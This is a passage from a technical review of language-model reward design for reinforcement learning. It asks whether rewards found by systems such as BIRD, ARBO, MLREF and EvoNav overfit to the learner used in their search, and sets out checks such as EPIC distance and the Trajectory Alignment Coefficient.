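Four more systems belong with those already described. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) searches for rewards that teach a robot to cross a crowd. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model build rewards from a pool of reusable terms. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) presents ARBO, in which a language model agent decides which past results to consult before it writes new candidate rewards. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model separate roles for exploring, refining and recombining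 rewards.

| System | Learner in the search | Learner for the final score | What changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | PPO | Same | Seeds | Matched or beat human rewards on 24 of 29 tasks |
| Text2Reward | PPO or SAC, by task (no ranking of candidates) | Same | No change of learner | No transfer result |
| ROSKA | PPO, with inherited weights | Same | No change of learner | No transfer result |
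| RDA | SAC | Same | No change of learner | No transfer result |
| BIRD, in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | PPO, IPPO or FastTD3, by benchmark | Same | No change of learner | No transfer result |
| ARBO, by Li and colleagues | PPO or DQN, by benchmark | Same | Seeds | Training curves; the headline scores on the robotic-hand tasks come from the search |
| R2E, by Chang and colleagues | Not named in the main text | Not named in the main text | Seeds | Highest average among the methods compared |
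| MLREF, by Liu and colleagues | 3,000 epochs, apparently of PPO | PPO, 20,000 epochs | Seeds and training length | The full system's choices held up on three tasks; those of reduced versions often did not |
| EvoNav, by Zhao and colleagues | A2C, then PPO | PPO | Algorithm and training length, during the search | 92.9% success before the PPO stage, 93.2% after it |

Of these papers, only EvoNav describes a change of algorithm in its main text. None of the main texts describes keeping the algorithm but changing a setting, such as the discount factor, for a finished reward.

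### Different learners on different benchmarks

BIRD is the broadest comparison in the table. It describes each search method in a short configuration file that states how the method writes, trains, scores and revises rewards. Methods that make the same choice run the same code, so accidental differences, such as how a program breaks ties, can't affect the comparison. BIRD implements 14 methods this way and compares six of them: Eureka, RDA, REvolve, RF-Agent, R* and CARD. REvolve keeps several populations of rewards, RF-Agent keeps a search tree, and R* swaps terms between earlier rewards and refits their numbers. CARD writes one reward at a time and screens it before training.

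Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every search trained 40 policies, except for CARD's, which used about a tenth of the training. The 21 tasks come from four benchmarks, each with its own learner:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Learner | Steps per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 10 | PPO, library defaults | 1 million |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated robots) | 5 | PPO, library defaults | 1 million |
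| Assistax (robot that cares for a patient) | 4 | IPPO, the benchmark's tuned settings | 20 million |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 2 | FastTD3, default settings | 1 million |

IPPO is a version of PPO for several agents that each learn separately. FastTD3 reuses stored experience, as SAC does.

REvolve did best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method consistently beat the rest. These results can't show that REvolve finds rewards that suit PPO and its relatives, even though HumanoidBench is the only benchmark with FastTD3. HumanoidBench also has a different robot, only two tasks, and five searches per task where Meta-World has ten. More importantly, each method wrote new rewards for HumanoidBench, and these were scored using FastTD3. No reward from a PPO search was trained with FastTD3, or vice versa.

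Using PPO on one benchmark and another algorithm on the next does not test whether a reward transfers between learners. Under Booth and colleagues' definition, showing that reward A is overfitted requires scoring both A and a rival reward B on the same task, first under the search learner and then under the other learners of interest, which gives at least four scores. BIRD's searches score many rewards under the search learner but never rescore them under another. The same is true of Text2Reward and of ARBO, which used PPO on three benchmarks and DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, for traffic lights.

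Running several benchmarks tests whether a search procedure works with more than one learner. The BIRD team started from RDA and tried 24 variants on four Meta-World tasks, all trained with PPO. The last variant, ERA-U, raised the average success rate by 0.21 over RDA. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in the signal that ranks the candidates. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S and ERA-U ranked first and second, and they kept those places when the team left out every task used during development. On the humanoid walking task, where FastTD3 did the training, the two tied for the highest average. So a procedure developed with PPO could also find good rewards for a different algorithm. This is useful to someone who can run a new search with their own learner, but it gives little evidence about whether the reward code itself can be copied to another learner.

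Two of the other methods in BIRD vary something besides the reward. DrEureka takes the reward found by its search, trains new policies with it under varied simulated physics, and compares them on a real robot. This changes the environment, which is also part of a learning context, but it doesn't test a second algorithm. In LIMEN, each candidate is a program that defines both the reward and the observations the policy receives. The winning reward has therefore been shown to work only with one set of network inputs, and anyone who copies it without those inputs is using a different learner.

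### What a modest learner does to a ranking

As mentioned earlier, the BIRD team chose a modest PPO because a stronger learner would hide the differences between rewards on several Meta-World tasks. They give no figures for this, but if it is right, it suggests a particular way in which rankings depend on the learner. A stronger learner may not favor different rewards so much as bring all of them close to the maximum. The following success rates are invented:

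| Reward | Modest PPO | Stronger learner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 97% |
| B | 60% | 99% |
| C | 30% | 98% |
| D | 0% | 96% |

A low rank correlation is concerning only when the underlying scores differ by amounts that matter. Kendall's rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.33, but a team that picked A with modest PPO and then switched to the stronger learner would lose just two percentage points compared with B. If all later training used the stronger learner, A would technically be overfitted, but few people would notice so small a loss. If later training were split evenly between the two learners, A would average 93% and B about 80%, so A would not be overfitted.

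On easy tasks, choosing rewards with a weak learner is probably harmless, and it spreads the scores far enough apart to rank. But it exaggerates how much the choice of reward matters. The gaps BIRD measures between search methods would probably also shrink with a stronger learner, because every method would find a reward that solves the task.

On hard tasks, if the stronger learner still fails under many rewards, a ranking from modest PPO may mislead because it favors rewards that help a weak learner make progress within a million steps. A stronger learner might do better with fewer guiding terms, as the robot-arm experiments with hindsight replay suggest. BIRD does not test this. It lists six limitations, including that the language model was not varied, but the use of a single learner per benchmark is not among them.

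### Few design choices clearly helped

The BIRD team also tested 30 individual design choices by adding each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks from Meta-World and MuJoCo, so PPO was the learner throughout. Only four choices clearly improved the results:

- showing the language model the last four turns of the search,
- summarizing the feedback it receives,
- scoring candidates by task success,
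- evaluating the checkpoint at which a policy earned the most of its own reward.

Using larger populations, starting from an earlier policy, and giving feedback on the separate terms of a reward had no clear benefit. The result for separate terms is surprising, because Eureka did much worse without this feedback in Ma and colleagues' own test. The two studies used different language models and tasks, and a choice without a clear benefit may still have an effect.

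Term-by-term feedback is one of the main ways information about PPO gets into a reward. If this feedback barely changes scores under PPO, it probably isn't adding much fit to PPO either, unless each gain in fit comes with a similar loss of general quality. The finding therefore weakens the case that feedback makes overfitting worse, at least for recent language models on tasks of this difficulty. Some of the case remains, because two of the four helpful choices also concern what the model learns from earlier training runs.

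The checkpoint rule is part of the learner, but it uses only the reward, so anyone who copies the reward can copy the rule too. It can't have contributed to BIRD's results on Assistax, where the program evaluates each policy only once, at the end of training.

The BIRD team suspects that later rounds of a search mainly adjust coefficients. If so, those rounds resemble older automated work such as the AutoRL system of Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), which tuned predefined reward terms on a large scale before language models began writing such terms.

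### New seeds with the same learner

ARBO's searches train every candidate reward with seed 0. On ten tasks for a pair of robotic hands, the best of ARBO's 128 candidates had an average success rate of 91.8% during the search, compared with 79.2% during the search for Eureka, the strongest of the five other methods. Li and colleagues then retrained the winning rewards with seeds 1 to 5, without changing any other settings, and plotted the training curves.

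Luck can still affect the comparison when all candidates share a seed. Two rewards may start from identical network weights, but training diverges from the first update, and weights that happen to suit one reward can hold back another. Retraining with five new seeds is therefore worthwhile because it can show whether the winning reward was lucky, though it can't show whether that reward works only with PPO.

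ARBO also gives the language model unusually thorough access to past training. For any earlier candidate, its agent can look up the score, the training curve of every reward term and the error messages. It reads about 177,000 tokens (units of text) per candidate, 45 times as many as Eureka. Much of that is probably environment code and repeated context, so the agent doesn't get 45 times as much information about the learner. Removing the stored results lowered performance on all four tasks Li and colleagues tested, and by more than removing the agent's own notes did. The search evidently depends on detailed records of how one learner responded to earlier rewards. What the agent learns from them will be partly about the task and partly about PPO.

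R2E assigns part of this adjustment to a separate role, the Guardian. After a first round of free exploration, the Guardian makes small changes to the best reward so far, smoothing and rescaling terms to make training steadier. The Explorer proposes unusual rewards, and the Evolver combines good ones. On a task in which a robotic hand turns an object, the Guardian's rewards scored 18.8 on average, the Evolver's 17.7 and the Explorer's 4.9. The Guardian has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from the current best reward, but removing the Guardian also caused a substantial drop in performance on a second robotic-hand task.

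The Guardian's usefulness is at odds with the way Chang and colleagues state the problem. They define the policy for a reward $r$ as the best possible one:

$$\pi_r = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

This formula doesn't include the learner. If training always found $\pi_r$, there would be no need to make a reward easier to train on. The Guardian can help only because real learners fall short of the optimum, and different learners fall short in different ways. Its edits are therefore among the most likely to lose their value under a new algorithm. Chang and colleagues retrain the final reward with five seeds, which doesn't test whether the edits still help when the algorithm changes.

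### Longer training

MLREF's rewards are weighted sums of separate terms, which Liu and colleagues call modules:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, m_k(s,a)$$

Here $m_k$ is a module, such as a term for closeness to an object, and $w_k$ is its weight. The weight depends partly on the language model's judgment and partly on how strongly the module's values correlated with the task score during training, allowing for a delay between the two. Modules with a high correlation get more weight.

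The learner's training curves thus affect the reward through a formula as well as through the language model. A module can also be given weight without having helped. If a robot's speed rises whenever its policy improves, for whatever reason, a speed term will correlate with success. Under another algorithm, the same term might rise at a different time or not at all, and the calculation would produce different weights.

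MLREF is the clearest case in the table of a changed training budget. During the search, each policy trained for 3,000 epochs. For the final score, Liu and colleagues trained new policies for 20,000 epochs with five seeds, using MLREF's rewards and those that Eureka and RF-Agent found. After this longer training, MLREF's rewards had the highest average on both groups of tasks, though their lead on the ten two-handed tasks was modest (0.708, compared with 0.664 for Eureka).

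Liu and colleagues also report that, on three tasks, the reward that scored highest during the full system's search was still the best after long training. When they removed parts of the system, the search often picked rewards that scored well in the short runs but did poorly in the long ones. They suggest that the reduced systems tend to overfit.

This is the most direct report of a selected generated reward failing a later test, but the result is hard to interpret. The paper doesn't give the search scores next to the final ones, so the size of the drop is unknown. It also doesn't make clear which rewards the winners were compared with. If the team compared the results of the three searches it ran for each task, chance alone would put the right one first on all three tasks one time in 27. Because the seeds and the training length changed together, a drop could come from a lucky first run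 as easily as from a reward that suits short training.

Steady improvement during a search also does not guarantee that the final reward will perform well after long training. Liu and colleagues use two tasks, one with a single robotic hand and one in which two hands throw and catch an object, to illustrate that MLREF improves smoothly while the other methods fluctuate. After long training, MLREF's final reward ranked last of the three methods on both tasks. On the first task it scored 11.75, with a standard deviation of 9.69 across seeds, against 17.11 for Eureka. On the second it succeeded 64% of the time, against 72% for Eureka and 66% for RF-Agent.

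Comparing results across papers can't replace the missing tests. On the task of closing a door outward, Eureka succeeds 97% of the time in ARBO's results and 27% in MLREF's, although MLREF trained the final policies for longer. Each team ran its own Eureka search with its own language model, so the rewards differed. Also, one figure is the best of up to 128 candidates on a single seed, while the other is an average over five new runs.

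A reward search may train on each candidate only briefly, as in ARBO's power-grid task. The policy has to keep a simulated grid running for four weeks, which takes 8,064 decisions, but the search trains it on each candidate reward for only 10,240 decisions, slightly more than one complete scenario. ARBO's best reward kept the grid running in more scenarios than any rival's, but the search selected it for what PPO can learn from it almost immediately. With a hundred times as much training, a different candidate might well have been selected.

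### A search that moves from A2C to PPO

EvoNav's robot has to reach a goal in a square 12 meters wide while up to 20 simulated people walk around. A full training run takes ten million steps, so Zhao and colleagues first evaluate rewards with methods that take less computation.

The first stage involves no training. It uses 100 recorded scenarios, each with ten different paths the robot might take. At every moment of a scenario, a fixed rule ranks the ten paths, with success above progress and progress above collision. The candidate reward ranks the same paths by the reward accumulated so far. The candidate's score is the average agreement between the two rankings:

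$$\text{Score}(R) = \operatorname{mean}_{j}\;\operatorname{mean}_{f}\;\operatorname{Corr}\big(a_{jf},\, b_{jf}\big)$$

Here $a_{jf}$ is the rule's ranking of the ten paths at frame $f$ of scenario $j$, and $b_{jf}$ is the candidate reward's ranking. Corr is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The program averages it over the roughly 200 frames of each scenario and then over the scenarios. The language model uses this score to evolve a population of eight rewards over ten generations.

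In the second stage, A2C trains a small policy under each reward for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward based on the results. This happens 16 times. In the third stage, PPO trains full policies for ten million steps, with three rounds of revision. The paper describes this last stage as reserved for a small subset of candidates, but in its pseudocode all eight reach it. The earlier stages therefore seem to improve candidates more than they eliminate them.

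| Reward | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (CrowdNav++) | 89.35% | 7.88% | 2.77% |
| After the first stage | 90.11% | 7.60% | 2.60% |
| After the A2C stage | 92.93% | 5.85% | 1.35% |
| After the PPO stage | 93.22% | 4.47% | 2.31% |

Zhao and colleagues say that their main comparison uses PPO with the same network for every reward, and these figures presumably come from the same procedure. If so, a reward revised on feedback from A2C beat the hand-written one by about 3.6 percentage points when both were used to train PPO. It also beat the rewards from CARD (91.35%) and Eureka (86.71%). This is the best evidence in these papers that feedback from one algorithm can help a language model improve a reward for another.

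It is uncertain how far this result extends. A2C and PPO are similar algorithms, and their results agreed more than those of any other pair in Booth and colleagues' gridworld, so a result for these two is weak evidence about SAC. To measure fit, the experiment would also have needed a search that used PPO from the beginning, with the same number of revisions. The reward from the A2C stage may be good for PPO and still be worse than the one that search would have found.

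The final stage added only 0.29 points of success, less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.6. It changed the kind of failure more than the number of failures. Collisions fell from 5.85% to 4.47%, but timeouts rose from 1.35% to 2.31%, so the full system is not the best on every measure, contrary to the paper's claim. The revisions may have adapted the reward to PPO, or the language model may have put more weight on avoiding people.

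A staged search also assumes that rewards that rank highly in a low-compute stage will rank highly in a high-compute one. Zhao and colleagues propose to check this with rank correlations between the stages, and they name 0.5 as the level that would show that the low-compute stages are effective guides. Instead of reporting these correlations, they show that the distribution of scores looks much the same in the second and third stages.

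Similar score distributions don't establish similar rankings. If three rewards score 90, 92 and 94 under A2C and 94, 92 and 90 under PPO, the distributions are identical but the rankings are reversed. Even a correlation of 0.5 between the rankings would be weak evidence with eight rewards, since unrelated rankings of eight items typically have correlations about 0.38 above or below zero. The language model also revises each reward once more after its last A2C run, so the first code PPO trains on differs slightly from the code scored under A2C.

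### Comparisons with hand-written rewards, and the cost of a test

Two studies described earlier each trained two hand-written rewards with two algorithms on the same task, an experiment that is missing for generated rewards. Their results differed. In one, FastTD3 and PPO each produced a usable gait only with the reward tuned for it. In the other, DDPG and PPO both did better with the same shaping reward on pushing tasks. There is no reason to expect results with generated rewards to be more consistent.

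Computing time doesn't seem to explain why nobody has done the same with the winning reward from a language model's search. On HumanoidBench, the most compute-intensive benchmark in BIRD, 93 searches took about 2,200 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or roughly 24 hours per search and 35 minutes per policy. At that rate, training five more policies under the winning reward would take about three hours, an eighth of the time the search took. Another algorithm might be slower, and its settings would need some tuning, but the BIRD team already had working versions of PPO and FastTD3.

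## Checking a reward without training a policy

Training a second learner under a finished reward can take hours, but several checks on a reward need no training. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons these checks can be useful. First, if a trained policy behaves badly, the policy alone doesn't show whether the reward is wrong or the learner failed to optimize a good one. Second, a policy can behave well under a wrong reward. Suppose a person prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent still goes to A, and the error appears only when A becomes unreachable and the agent chooses C.

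### EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues introduced the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures how different two rewards are. The calculation starts by removing any potential-based shaping, which can't change the best policy. It replaces the reward for each transition, a single step from state $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

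Here $A$, $S$ and $S'$ are a random action and two random states. The three added terms are averages over steps that leave $s'$, steps that leave $s$, and steps from anywhere. In the button-press task, suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99, the position next to the button has a potential of 20, and the arm's starting position has a potential of zero. Shaping adds 19.8 to a step from the start to the button and subtracts 20 from every step that leaves the button. The first added term multiplies that loss by 0.99, which cancels the 19.8. The terms that contain the average potential of random states cancel one another.

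The program then computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change the correlation, so scale, like shaping, doesn't affect the distance.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal for one reward loses little under another if the distance between the two is small enough. The loss is at most

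$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ is the typical size of the reward and $K$, which is at least 1, grows if the chosen transitions poorly cover what the optimal policies do. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a distance of 0.2, this allows a loss of at least 320 times the typical reward. If all rewards are about the same size, no policy can lose more than 200 times that amount, so the guarantee is empty at this distance. It also applies only to optimal policies, which a real learner may never reach.

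In practice, EPIC can still detect bad rewards. Gleave and colleagues compared several learned rewards with the true one in a simulated maze. Two of them had distances of about 0.04 and 0.07, and policies trained with them scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of policies trained with the true reward. Two others had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and new policies trained with them scored about −27 and −31. These two came from a method that trains a reward and a policy together. The original policies had scored about −5, so anyone who looked only at those would have accepted both rewards. EPIC can therefore expose a reward that works only for the policy it was trained with, if the reward is also far from the correct one.

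The result depends on which transitions go into the comparison. For example, a reward called Mirage matches the true reward except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was nearly zero on an expert's transitions and 0.02 on a random policy's, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two. Policies trained with Mirage scored about −30.

### EPIC on generated rewards

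*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that the best Meta-World rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were at a distance of about 0.2 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. By the formula above, these distances correspond to correlations of 0.92 and about 0.16. Rewards from a fourth method, developed for the racing game Gran Turismo, were about 0.3 from the reference. On four MuJoCo tasks, the methods' rewards were between 0.3 and 0.45 from the reference, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

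Further rounds did not generally bring the rewards closer to the reference. On Meta-World, the average rise was at most 0.06 for any method. On MuJoCo, only CARD's rewards moved closer, mainly because its first attempts at two tasks had been little better than random.

Distance also barely predicted the task score. The rank correlation was −0.08 on Meta-World and +0.08 on MuJoCo, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. This may be consistent with the maze results, because the distances there ran from 0.04 to 0.78, whereas the BIRD team compared rewards that had each been the best of their round. EPIC is probably better at separating sound rewards from wrong ones than at ranking several sound ones. The remaining differences in score may come from luck, or from the scale and shaping that EPIC removes.

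BIRD's transitions came only from competent policies, so a fault like Mirage's could have gone unnoticed. Such a sample also gives little weight to states that beginners visit and experts avoid. Learners spend much of their early training in those states, and the reward there may determine whether they improve at all.

### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

EPIC needs a trusted reward for comparison, which a new task usually lacks. Muslimani and colleagues use a person's judgment instead. In their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a person ranks a set of trajectories, and a program ranks the same ones by their discounted return under the reward. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that allows for ties:

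$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking.

In one example, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes 10% of the time and otherwise drives safely earns 4 on average, so this driver ranks above a parked car under the reward. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The two rankings of the four cases agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

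Scaling the reward doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if the trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions. A person may not need to rank many trajectories. In the Hungry Thirsty gridworld, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those computed from 1,200. With 25 trajectories, the average correlation was 0.93.

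In a 2025 study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose the better of two rewards for this gridworld. Each did this with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. The "expert" ranking came from the task score, not from a person. Participants picked the better reward 65% of the time with the reward functions alone, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with the coefficient and plot. Their average workload rating, on a seven-point scale, fell from 3.19 with the reward functions alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the coefficient and plot.

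Most of the choices were between a usable reward and a broken one. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger in a 200-step episode. The study is good evidence that the coefficient helps people avoid broken rewards, but it hardly tests whether people can use the coefficient to choose between two good ones.

Muslimani and colleagues compared rewards by training agents with Q-learning and two similar algorithms, each at 18 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. One of the rewards, [0, 0, 10, 10], is ten times the task score, so it describes the task correctly. Agents trained with it averaged only about 50 steps without hunger, with a standard deviation of 34, while the best possible policy reaches about 96 on the layout that the researchers solved exactly. This spread shows that a correct reward can lead to very different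 results, but it combines the effects of algorithm, settings and seed, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the coefficient on a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, all participants saw the return of each trajectory, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. The researchers then used SAC to train policies with each person's final reward. The policies landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group that saw the coefficient and 20% for the group that didn't ($p = 0.042$). The group that saw the coefficient also reported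 about 30% less workload, though it still adjusted the weights 44 times per person on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

The groups were very small. Among the five people without the coefficient, the average and its standard error were both 0.20. For five success rates between 0 and 1, this is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. One more successful reward would have doubled the group's average. The test also used only SAC, so it doesn't show whether these rewards would work with PPO.

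### Ranking stored trajectories before training

CARD uses a similar comparison to decide whether a new reward is worth training on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure. CARD always trains a policy with the first reward and stores trajectories from it, some successful and some not. When the language model revises the reward, CARD uses the new code to score the stored trajectories by their average return per step:

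$$\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

Ideally, every successful trajectory would score higher than every failed one, but CARD accepts the reward if this holds in more than 80% of comparisons. It then trains a policy and adds the new trajectories to the store. If the reward fails the check, CARD skips training and shows the language model the percentage and the details of two trajectories.

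Sun and colleagues average the reward over steps because an episode often ends as soon as the robot succeeds, so a failed attempt can collect more reward by lasting longer. This adjustment can hide a fault in the reward. Under the earlier reward, at $\gamma = 0.99$, hovering next to the button for 500 steps earns 49.7 in total, while pressing it at once earns 10. The reward passes the check because hovering earns only about 0.1 per step and pressing earns 10, but a good learner would still hover because it maximizes the total.

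CARD's check also depends partly on the learner, because PPO or SAC produced the stored trajectories. If the learner never hovered, CARD can't test the next reward on an example of hovering. It also has no successes to compare with the failures if the learner never succeeded.

In Sun and colleagues' door-unlocking example, the first revision, based on training results, did not help. After feedback from a trajectory comparison, the language model added a large bonus for success, rewrote the gripping term and removed a rotation term, and the success rate rose significantly. The bonus may have made the right behavior earn the most reward, or the other changes may have made the reward easier for this learner to use. To find out whether the check rejects the right rewards, someone would also have to train policies with the rejected ones.

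The BIRD team tried a simpler check while developing a search method on four Meta-World tasks. Before training, a verifier checked that each candidate reward function gave a scripted expert a higher reward than a random policy. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. A control search without the verifier reached the same average score, and the team eventually dropped it. Almost any reward with a term for approaching the object would pass this test, including one that makes hovering near the object the best behavior. Comparing the expert with near misses, such as an arm that reaches the button and stops, would be a harder test than comparing it with random movements.

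### Solving a small problem exactly

In a small enough environment, value iteration can show which behavior a reward makes best, as in Booth and colleagues' check of their participants' rewards. The program gives every state an initial value of zero and then repeatedly updates it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

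An exact solution gives the best policy only for the transition rules used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues describe two gridworld rewards, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a longer route, away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, so EPIC detects a difference that an exact solution of the version without slipping would miss.

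Hungry Thirsty has only 64 states for a given layout: 16 positions, each with the agent hungry or not and thirsty or not. A robot arm has far too many to enumerate. If 12 numbers describe its state and each is divided into ten ranges, there are $10^{12}$ combinations. A designer can instead script a few bad behaviors and calculate the reward each earns. On HumanoidBench, the BIRD team wrote policies that made a humanoid hop while facing backward or rock in place, and these earned about as much reference reward as the better learned policies. If a bad behavior earns more than the intended one, the reward is wrong, but a reward that passes this test may still favor a bad behavior that nobody scripted.

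### Correct rewards that still depend on the learner

These checks test which behavior a reward favors, whereas overfitting to a learner concerns the policy that a particular learner reaches with that reward. The table shows these checks applied to four rewards for the button task, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The correct reward gives 10 for pressing the button.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the correct reward | Best behavior | What can depend on the learner |
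|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for pressing | 0 | Press | Whether it ever presses the button and can learn from it |
| 1 for pressing | 0 | Press | Whether SAC at a fixed temperature acts too randomly |
| 10 for pressing, plus potential-based shaping | 0 | Press | How quickly it learns |
| 10 for pressing, plus 0.5 per step next to the button | Above 0 | Hover | Whether it discovers that hovering pays more |

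The first three rewards also rank pressing above hovering, so they pass every check. But any of them could train well under PPO and badly under another learner, or the reverse. EPIC can't distinguish between them because it removes the differences in scale and shaping that learners respond to.

The discount factor is the only part of the learner that these checks consider. For the fourth reward, comparing pressing with hovering gives a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and −1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A designer can find this kind of dependence without training anything by repeating the calculation for every discount factor that later users might choose.

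The same arithmetic can help diagnose a failure after it has occurred. In the space-robot study, it showed that hovering was not the best behavior in PPO's run at a discount factor of 0.97.

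## Testing a reward on learners its search never used

A few dozen extra training runs can show whether a reward found with PPO also works with other learners. The tester trains several learners under the finished reward and some alternative rewards, then compares the task scores. The tester should make most decisions before the first run, because someone who already knows the scores can usually find a setting or a checkpoint that favors either the finished reward or the alternatives.

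### Choosing the learners

The held-out learners should be ones that the reward will plausibly meet, since whether a reward is overfitted depends on that range. For a reward found with PPO, the options run from small changes to large ones:

| Change | Example | Likely reason if the winner loses its lead |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | PPO at the same settings | The winning run was lucky |
| Longer budget | PPO for ten times as many steps | The reward favors fast early progress |
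| Changed setting | PPO with $\gamma$ = 0.95 instead of 0.99 | The balance between its terms depends on discounting |
| Another algorithm | SAC | It relies on how PPO explores or handles reward scale |

Changing the random seed doesn't test the reward on a new learner, but testers still need new seeds to tell whether a different result comes from the learner or from chance. Training for longer matters most when the search used short runs. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), for example, a language model revises the reward after short "probe" runs with PPO, and full-length PPO training follows only at the end.

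Changing the algorithm often changes other settings too, as it did in Text2Reward. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), which has GPT-4o write functions that measure progress on a task, lists a discount factor of 0.8 for PPO and 0.99 for SAC. If a reward worked with one of these learners and failed with the other, the discount factor alone could explain the difference. Adding PPO at 0.99 as a third learner would help separate the effect of the discount factor from that of the algorithm.

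### Choosing the rewards

A new learner may do worse because it is weaker, so the test needs other rewards for comparison. The reference reward is the obvious choice, although its designers may have tuned it to a particular learner, which the tester should name if known. The sparse task score is a useful second control, because a learner that does as well with it alone didn't need the generated reward.

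Two more rewards can come from the search itself. One is the runner-up, which may have lost by luck. The other is the best candidate from the first round, which the language model wrote before seeing any training results. If the winner beats this candidate under PPO but loses to it under SAC, the later revisions probably adapted the reward to PPO.

These tests evaluate one reward, but evaluating a search method requires testing the winners of several searches, because their quality varies. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that the average candidate fails and that finding the best ones takes several runs.

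### Making the comparison fair

Each learner must be able to solve the task under at least one reward. Booth and colleagues explicitly assume this, because otherwise a tester could make any reward look overfitted by picking an algorithm that can't learn. If SAC fails under all five rewards, the tester can't use its results to tell which reward is better, and should fix or replace SAC before drawing conclusions.

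Tuning the learner for only one reward can bias the comparison. If the tester adjusts SAC's learning rate until the reference reward works and then tries the generated reward at the same rate, the reference reward has an advantage. Human rewards had the same advantage over Eureka's when Ma and colleagues used hyperparameters tuned for the human rewards. It is fairer to give every reward the same number of attempts, for example four settings with one seed each, and then train each reward with new seeds at its best setting. Using default settings for every reward is also fair, and it is the more realistic test if later users are unlikely to tune anything.

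Each learner should also get the training budget that its future users are likely to have, because a reward's rank can depend on how long training lasts. The learners don't need equal budgets, since the held-out test compares rewards within each learner. Hamed and colleagues gave PPO 2,048 parallel simulations and SAC only one, so matching the two by steps would give very different amounts of training from matching them by hours.

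The test should also select checkpoints the way users will. If they will deploy the last policy, the test should score the last policy. Picking the checkpoint with the highest task score is reasonable only if users can measure that score during training.

### The search learner as its own control

A low correlation between PPO's and SAC's results is hard to interpret without knowing how well PPO's results correlate with those from a second set of PPO runs, because that is roughly the highest correlation PPO could have with any other learner. Booth and colleagues' gridworld experiments did not include this comparison.

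The earlier model, which divides a score into general quality $G$, fit $L$ and luck $N$, shows how to use the ceiling. Two single PPO runs share both general quality and fit, while a PPO run and a SAC run share only general quality. If both learners are equally noisy, dividing one correlation by the other removes the luck:

$$\frac{\operatorname{corr}(\text{PPO}, \text{SAC})}{\operatorname{corr}(\text{PPO}, \text{PPO again})} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G) + \operatorname{Var}(L)}$$

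With the invented variance shares from before (50% general quality, 30% fit, 20% luck), this gives 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. These are ordinary correlations, and the division isn't valid for Kendall's rank correlation.

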